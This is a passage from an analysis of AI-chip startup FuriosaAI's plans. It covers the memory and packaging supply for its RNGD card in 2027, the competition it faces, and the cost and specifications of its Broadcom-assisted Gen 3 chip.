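The small size of FuriosaAI's order could make its HBM supply more or less secure. A supplier can provide 2,400 wafers a year without reducing supply to important customers, and SK hynix may want to be seen supporting a Korean chip designer whose largest investor is the state. But SK hynix could also drop the order with little loss of income. An industry source told 전 in September that there was practically no HBM left on the market, so FuriosaAI probably couldn't replace a missed delivery by buying elsewhere.

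FuriosaAI says it has already secured the memory. That is reassuring if it signed a firm order before the worst of the shortage, but if it has only a forecast, the supplier can sell the stacks to a customer who pays more.

The shortage would also affect FuriosaAI's servers, which need ordinary memory for their conventional processors. If each server had 1,000 gigabytes, 5,000 servers would need 5 million gigabytes, more than twice the HBM on the cards. Customers who add cards to servers they already own would avoid most of this cost, so high memory prices may lead buyers to choose the card alone.

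### A memory type that suppliers are leaving behind

HBM3E succeeded HBM3, and HBM4 followed. The investment bank William Blair expected HBM4 to go into new accelerators in 2026. HBM4 doubles the width of the connection to 2,048 bits, and each line can carry more than 11 gigabits a second. One HBM4 stack can therefore deliver about 2.8 terabytes a second, nearly twice the bandwidth of a whole RNGD card, whose stacks deliver 0.75 each.

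William Blair also says that memory makers moved towards HBM because it was more profitable than their other products. They could move from HBM3 to HBM4 for the same reason, since both use much the same factory capacity and HBM4 sells for more. But the makers of the most advanced GPUs have moved on from HBM3, so FuriosaAI has fewer rich competitors for any HBM3 that SK hynix and Samsung still make.

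Neither supplier appears to have announced when it will stop making HBM3. Suppliers that discontinue a chip usually let customers place a final order. FuriosaAI would then have to guess all its future RNGD card sales and pay for the memory at once.

The planned Renegade+ card would partly avoid this limit because it uses HBM3E, but it needs more memory. If all 40,000 cards were Renegade+ models with about 72 gigabytes each, the total would rise by half, to 2.88 million gigabytes. FuriosaAI would also be bidding for the type of memory that Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs use. Moving RNGD to HBM4 isn't practical because the wider connection would require a new chip.

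### Packaging at TSMC

The claim about memory and "fab capacity" doesn't mention packaging, the step in which TSMC joins the processors and memory. FuriosaAI can't use either until that step is done. The company may count packaging as part of TSMC's capacity, and Peddie's "supply chain" could include it too.

The quantity is again small. If the silicon base that carries the processor and its two memory stacks measures 1,000 square millimetres, the formula for gross dies gives about 49 per wafer. If 95% of the packages survive assembly, 40,000 cards need about 860 of these wafers, or 72 a month. That would be less than 0.1% of a capacity of 100,000 a month, roughly what analysts expected TSMC to reach by the end of 2026.

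Packaging could still delay the cards. Large customers book packaging capacity well in advance, and TSMC has little reason to move a small batch ahead of their orders. In the middle case above, each failed package would also waste a $290 processor and $960 of memory, and FuriosaAI would then have to replace memory stacks that are hard to buy. FuriosaAI's packaging capacity for 2027 is not public, and the company hasn't addressed it separately.

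### How large 40,000 cards is

By the specifications given earlier, 40,000 RNGD cards have as much 8-bit arithmetic capacity as about 10,300 H100s and as much memory bandwidth as about 17,900. In 2024, Elon Musk's xAI put 100,000 H100s, a GPU Nvidia has since replaced twice, into a single cluster in Memphis. FuriosaAI's planned output for all of 2027 would have less than a fifth of that cluster's capacity on either measure.

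Other designers of inference chips are a fairer comparison, but they rarely publish how many units they make, and their chips differ so much that unit counts are hard to compare. Groq, an American company, planned in 2024 to deploy 108,000 chips by early 2025. Each Groq chip of that generation held only 0.23 gigabytes of memory, so all 108,000 could hold about 25,000 gigabytes of model weights, compared with 1.92 million gigabytes for FuriosaAI's 40,000 cards. The memory on those chips was far faster than FuriosaAI's, but running one large model took hundreds of Groq chips.

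SambaNova, another American designer, doesn't seem to have published a production target for its newest chip, so only its funding can be compared with FuriosaAI's. In February it announced $350 million to expand manufacturing and cloud capacity (SambaNova, 2026). *SambaNova targets US$10B valuation as demand rises for cheaper AI inference* (Hess, 2026) reported that by June the company was discussing a further $800 million to $1 billion at a $10 billion valuation. That is more than three times FuriosaAI's valuation. FuriosaAI is therefore raising money on a similar scale to its smaller competitors, and even they may be able to outbid it for scarce parts.

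### Selling a 2024 chip in 2027

FuriosaAI unveiled RNGD in August 2024 and wrote in its press release that the chip was "positioned to be the most efficient data center accelerator" for large language models. A customer who takes delivery in December 2027 will get a design more than three years old.

The competition has changed since then. SambaNova introduced its SN50 chip in February 2026 and claimed it was up to five times as fast as competing chips and could run AI agents at a third of the cost of GPUs. These claims are no easier to check than FuriosaAI's. SoftBank will be the first to install the SN50, in data centres in Japan. Nvidia's Rubin GPU, used in its Vera Rubin systems, has about 22 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth, nearly 15 times as much as an RNGD card. It also costs far more and uses far more power, but an operator who can supply the power and cooling needs far fewer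 Rubin GPUs than RNGD cards.

On its server page, FuriosaAI argues that most data centres have more demand for AI than power to run it, and that RNGD adds capacity "without a new facility or a new cooling system". Old buildings with air-cooled racks won't be any easier to convert in 2027, so this argument should stay valid longer than a claim about speed. But it limits FuriosaAI to customers who are short of power or cooling, and other companies can make low-power cards too.

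Better software could also keep the chip competitive for longer, as it did with Warboy. Rojas sees existing software and years of trust in established suppliers as the main barriers to selling in America and Europe, and making more cards won't remove either barrier.

FuriosaAI is also developing its sales channels. According to KoreaTechDesk, by February the Korean IT company SysOne had agreed to distribute RNGD cards and servers to government bodies, and FuriosaAI was setting up demonstration data centres in Korea, the United States, Portugal and Malaysia. A distribution agreement isn't an order, and the demonstration sites will use some of the cards. A company representative acknowledged to 이 in July that many chip companies had developed good technology and then failed to expand their market.

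RNGD's age will matter most in the second half of 2027, when monthly output should be at its highest and customers will know that Gen 3 is due the following year. Customers who need a low-power card immediately may still buy RNGD, but others will have a good reason to wait for Gen 3.

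## The third-generation chip due in 2028 and its claim on the money

FuriosaAI is developing its third-generation chip, Gen 3 or "Stork", with Broadcom. Samples are due in the first half of 2028, according to TrendForce's *Broadcom Partners With FuriosaAI on 2nm AI Chip Reportedly Made by TSMC* (2026). Most of the design costs come earlier, because engineers have to send the finished layout to the foundry several months before that, probably in the second half of 2027. FuriosaAI therefore has to pay for Gen 3's design while it is also paying to double RNGD production.

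Investors knew that the round would pay for both RNGD production and the third-generation chip. Asia Business Daily's report on the state fund's decision listed developing chips with HBM4 memory as the first aim. In the press release that Design & Reuse ran, John Yetimoglu, Infinitum's chief investment officer, said his firm was convinced that FuriosaAI could both sell RNGD worldwide and deliver Gen 3.

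FuriosaAI is aiming to bring Gen 3 to market in 2028, as 전 reported in September. That would be at most eleven months after the first samples, but RNGD took twenty months to go from its first samples to its first large delivery. At that pace, Gen 3 would arrive in volume between September 2029 and early 2030. "Samples" could also mean chips that customers can test, which come later in development. Gen 3 would probably still slip into 2029 in that case, because RNGD took more than a year to go from that stage to its first large delivery. Until Gen 3 arrives, RNGD will probably have to bring in most of the company's revenue.

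### What Broadcom supplies and what FuriosaAI keeps

FuriosaAI (2026) announced the partnership with Broadcom on 27 May. Broadcom sells networking chips and helps large companies, including Google and Meta, turn their own designs into finished accelerators. FuriosaAI keeps the Tensor Contraction Processor architecture and the software that runs models on it, which distinguish its chips from others.

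According to Converge Digest, Broadcom's contribution includes packaging, circuit designs for PCIe (the standard connection between a card and a server) and Ethernet technology for linking chips. Broadcom will also provide network switches. Korean reports describe the arrangement as a turnkey service, which normally means that Broadcom would manage manufacturing too, but the company's own post doesn't mention this. TSMC will make the chip's processor dies, according to the same reports.

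The networking matters because the largest models don't fit on one chip. Many use a design called mixture of experts, which divides the model into smaller networks and sends each token to only a few of them. Those networks may be on different chips, so any chip may need to exchange data quickly with any other. Nvidia connects its GPUs with its own technology, NVLink. FuriosaAI plans to use Broadcom's Ethernet links, which it reportedly sees as an alternative to Nvidia's closed system.

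TrendForce, citing ZDNet Korea, put the contract for Broadcom's help in the "KRW 200 billion range", which in Korean usage means from 200 billion to just under 300 billion won. That is about $151 million to $227 million at the exchange rate of the funding round. The figure is an industry estimate that neither FuriosaAI nor Broadcom appears to have confirmed.

Industry sources in the same report said Broadcom had set its turnkey prices for giants such as Google, even though its technology differed little from competitors'. Some customers left because of the cost, and Broadcom began looking for business among chip startups. FuriosaAI may therefore have had some bargaining power. But its Korean rivals Rebellions and DeepX were reportedly considering working with Broadcom too, so Broadcom's help may not give FuriosaAI a lasting advantage over them.

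### The specifications shown in September

FuriosaAI vice president Cho Young-jin presented Gen 3's specifications at a chip design conference in Korea in September 2026. These are design targets, since no chip exists yet. The table compares the figures 전 reported with RNGD's.

| | RNGD | Gen 3 | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process node | TSMC 5 nm | TSMC 2 nm | |
| Compute dies | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Total area of compute dies | 653 mm² | Nearly 1,700 mm² | 2.6 |
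| HBM stacks | 2 | 12 | 6 |
| Memory | 48 GB | 576 GB | 12 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.5 TB/s | 48 TB/s | 32 |
| Operations per second | 512 trillion (8-bit) or 1,024 trillion (4-bit) | 32,000 trillion (precision not stated) | 62.5 or 31 |

The company's multiples for memory and bandwidth are correct, but its claim of 32 times the arithmetic speed doesn't match RNGD's usual figure of 512 trillion operations a second, which is its 8-bit rate. The new chip's 32 petaflops, or 32,000 trillion operations a second, would be 62.5 times that rate.

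The claim holds only against RNGD's 4-bit rate, which is twice its 8-bit rate, and even then the exact multiple is 31.25. The 32 petaflops are therefore probably a 4-bit figure. If Gen 3 also runs half as fast at 8 bits, it would reach about 16 petaflops, again about 31 times RNGD's speed at that precision. The lower figure is the relevant one for customers who run models at 8 bits.

Cho also said Gen 3 is physically about eight times as large as RNGD. Its two compute dies together have only 2.6 times the area of RNGD's single die, so he was presumably counting the whole package, including the memory and the separate dies for input and output. Standard chipmaking equipment can print at most about 858 square millimetres in one exposure, and each compute die is close to that limit, which explains why the design has two.

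The arithmetic target looks achievable, since Nvidia rates its Rubin GPU, which also has two very large dies, at 50 petaflops for 4-bit inference. Gen 3 would have about a third less arithmetic throughput than Rubin but more than twice its memory bandwidth. That balance should suit decode, but Gen 3 is due in 2028, two years after Rubin and the same year Nvidia plans to release another generation, Feynman.

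Whether FuriosaAI can meet its bandwidth target depends on which memory it can get. To reach 48 terabytes a second with twelve stacks, each stack must supply 4 terabytes a second. HBM4 has 2,048 data lines per stack, so each line would have to carry about 15.6 gigabits a second, well above HBM4's roughly 11. The company announced "HBM4/4E" memory, but the September figure seems to require HBM4E, the faster successor. With HBM4 at 2.8 terabytes a second per stack, Gen 3 would have about 34 terabytes a second, or 22 times RNGD's bandwidth.

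FuriosaAI doesn't seem to have published how much power Gen 3 will use. At the RNGD card's ratio of bandwidth to power, Gen 3's 48 terabytes a second would take about 5.8 kilowatts. Even if Gen 3 were three times as efficient, it would draw about 1.9 kilowatts, nearly eleven times as much as an RNGD card. Data centres usually cool chips that hot with liquid, so Gen 3 may not suit the air-cooled buildings for which FuriosaAI promotes RNGD.

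### Twelve memory stacks for every chip

The 40,000 RNGD cards planned for 2027 need 80,000 memory stacks. The same number of stacks would equip about 6,700 Gen 3 chips, which use twelve each. Those chips would have more than five times the total bandwidth of the 40,000 cards, because each new stack is much faster. FuriosaAI would need only 1,250 Gen 3 chips, with 15,000 stacks, to match the bandwidth of its entire 2027 output.

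FuriosaAI can't move stacks from one chip to the other, though, because RNGD uses HBM3 and Gen 3 uses HBM4E. Gen 3's stacks also hold 48 gigabytes each, twice as much as RNGD's. The 6,700 chips would therefore need about 3.84 million gigabytes, twice as much memory as the 40,000 cards. At the $20 per gigabyte assumed earlier for RNGD, that memory would cost about $77 million, or $11,500 per chip. HBM4E will probably cost more per gigabyte than HBM3, so the total could be much higher.

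The processors would cost far less. TrendForce's *TSMC’s 2nm Wafers Rumored to Soar to $30K Per Unit* (2025) reported a price of about $30,000 per wafer. A wafer fits about 60 dies of 850 square millimetres, by the formula used earlier for RNGD. If half of them work, each wafer would supply 15 chips, at $2,000 each before packaging. The 6,700 chips would need fewer than 450 wafers.

The industry source who spoke to 전 had good reason to doubt that a startup could get enough HBM for Gen 3. The shortage may still be worsening when FuriosaAI prepares its first large batch, and the company would have to compete for the newest type of memory with the makers of the most advanced GPUs.

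FuriosaAI would have to reserve memory for the first batch before it had sold any of the chips. If that batch were the same size as RNGD's, 4,000 units, it would need 48,000 memory stacks. FuriosaAI's reply was that supply would follow once the chip was a commercial success. That could be true of the second batch, because a company with signed orders can borrow against them, pay deposits and offer a memory maker several years of business.

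### Can Broadcom get the memory?

People in the industry told 전 that FuriosaAI had accepted Broadcom's high price because of Broadcom's influence over the supply chain. FuriosaAI doesn't seem to have confirmed this, but Broadcom does have far more influence over suppliers than FuriosaAI has. In July 2026, Broadcom signed a memorandum with Samsung covering more than $200 billion of business by 2030, according to 박's *삼성전자, 브로드컴과 290조원 AI 반도체 협력* (2026). Under the memorandum, Samsung would supply HBM for Broadcom's next generation of AI accelerators and offer its own 2-nanometre manufacturing and packaging.

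The HBM is the part that could help FuriosaAI, because TSMC is due to make Gen 3's dies. But a memorandum is usually a statement of intent, and the report doesn't say whether the memory could go into a startup's chip. It isn't public whether Broadcom or FuriosaAI will buy the memory for Gen 3.

Broadcom could also help FuriosaAI get manufacturing capacity at TSMC. Lapedus, in *Foundryecosystem Report*, described a shortage of the most advanced foundry capacity and some kinds of advanced packaging in May 2026. A startup that needs a few hundred wafers may get them more easily as part of Broadcom's much larger orders than on its own.

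But Broadcom's other customers need the same parts. Broadcom expects about $115 billion in AI chip revenue in its 2027 financial year and $230 billion in 2028, according to *삼성전자, HBM·파운드리 협력 강조…AI ASIC 시장 겨냥* (박, 2026). Even at the top of the estimated range, FuriosaAI's whole contract would be less than 0.2% of the 2027 figure. If Broadcom had too little memory for everyone, it would have a strong commercial reason to supply its largest customers before FuriosaAI.

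Broadcom therefore probably improves FuriosaAI's chances of getting enough memory for samples and a small first batch. FuriosaAI would need a written allocation to guarantee tens of thousands of stacks a year, and neither company appears to have announced one.

### What a 2-nanometre chip costs to develop

The usual estimate of the cost of designing a fairly large 2-nanometre chip, from the consultancy International Business Strategies, is $725 million, more than the entire Series D. Tom's Hardware's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design* reports that software accounts for about $314 million and verification, the work of checking the design for faults, for about $154 million. Taiwan's Commercial Times gave the same total in 2025, citing supply-chain sources, but those sources seem to have been repeating the consultancy's estimate, since the number is identical.

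FuriosaAI will probably spend less than the estimate. TechSpot's *A 2nm-capable wafer fab will come with a $28 billion tag* explains that the figure assumes a company with no existing designs to reuse, and that startups often find cheaper ways to work. FuriosaAI already has an architecture and a compiler, and it is getting many of the connection circuits from Broadcom. But Gen 3 is unusually large and complicated, and a serious fault in the samples could mean paying for new masks and waiting months for another set of chips.

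The table shows how much of the $620 million would remain at different development costs. The last column subtracts the $60 million to $160 million estimated earlier for making the 2027 RNGD cards.

| Assumed cost of Gen 3 | Left from the round | Left after the 2027 RNGD batch |
|---|---|---|
| $151 million (Broadcom contract, low end) | $469 million | $309 million to $409 million |
| $227 million (Broadcom contract, high end) | $393 million | $233 million to $333 million |
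| $411 million (general estimate without software) | $209 million | $49 million to $149 million |
| $725 million (full general estimate) | $105 million short | $165 million to $265 million short |

The first two rows are too optimistic, because FuriosaAI also has to pay its own engineers and possibly some manufacturing costs outside the contract. The last row is probably too pessimistic. Something near the third row seems most plausible. It would leave enough money for the RNGD batch but little for sales staff, customer support, a delay or the first Gen 3 production order.

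Sales of the 2027 RNGD cards, estimated earlier at $200 million to $400 million, could cover most or all of the shortfall in the last row. If the cards sold slowly, FuriosaAI would have to borrow, raise more money before its planned share listing, or spend less on one of the two chips.

RNGD production is easier to cut than Gen 3 development, because FuriosaAI could halve its production order and still have 20,000 cards to sell, but it couldn't sell an unfinished chip design. Once Gen 3 is well under way, the company would probably reduce RNGD orders before it stopped development, unless its supply contracts made the cut too expensive. But selling fewer cards would also leave less revenue to pay for Gen 3.

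### Buyers who wait for Gen 3

When FuriosaAI publishes details about Gen 3, it gives customers a reason to put off buying RNGD. Marketers call this the Osborne effect, after an American computer maker that went bankrupt in 1983. Many people blamed the bankruptcy on the company's early announcement of a new model, though some later accounts dispute this.

Customers also have to consider what their hardware will be worth later. 황 (2026), in *브로드컴, 앤트로픽 AI칩 구매에 630억달러 조달 지원*, notes that AI chips can lose value quickly when a newer product appears. Broadcom has agreed to bear part of that risk in a $63 billion financing arrangement for chips that Anthropic, an AI developer, will lease. That is about a hundred times the size of FuriosaAI's round. FuriosaAI could offer trade-ins or leases to a few customers, but that would tie up cash it needs for production and design.

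The risk is probably moderate for most of the 2027 cards. Suppose a company needs more capacity in September 2027 and expects to use its hardware for four years. If Gen 3 arrives in volume in June 2029, a company that waited for it would go without the extra capacity for 21 months, almost half of those four years. It would be more likely to buy RNGD or a competitor's product than to wait.

The two chips also seem to suit different buyers. FuriosaAI describes Gen 3 as a chip for hyperscale customers, the operators of the largest data centres. A bank with air-cooled racks may have no use for it. Waiting for Gen 3 makes more sense for large projects with flexible dates, such as the last stage of the Stockholm data centre.

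FuriosaAI would be worse off without a successor to RNGD. Customers who adapt their services to FuriosaAI's software want to know that there will be another chip to run them on. Gen 3 uses the same basic architecture, so much of that work should carry over, which makes RNGD a safer purchase. Without Gen 3, the company would also approach its planned listing in the second half of 2028 with one ageing product, which uses a type of memory that suppliers may soon stop making.
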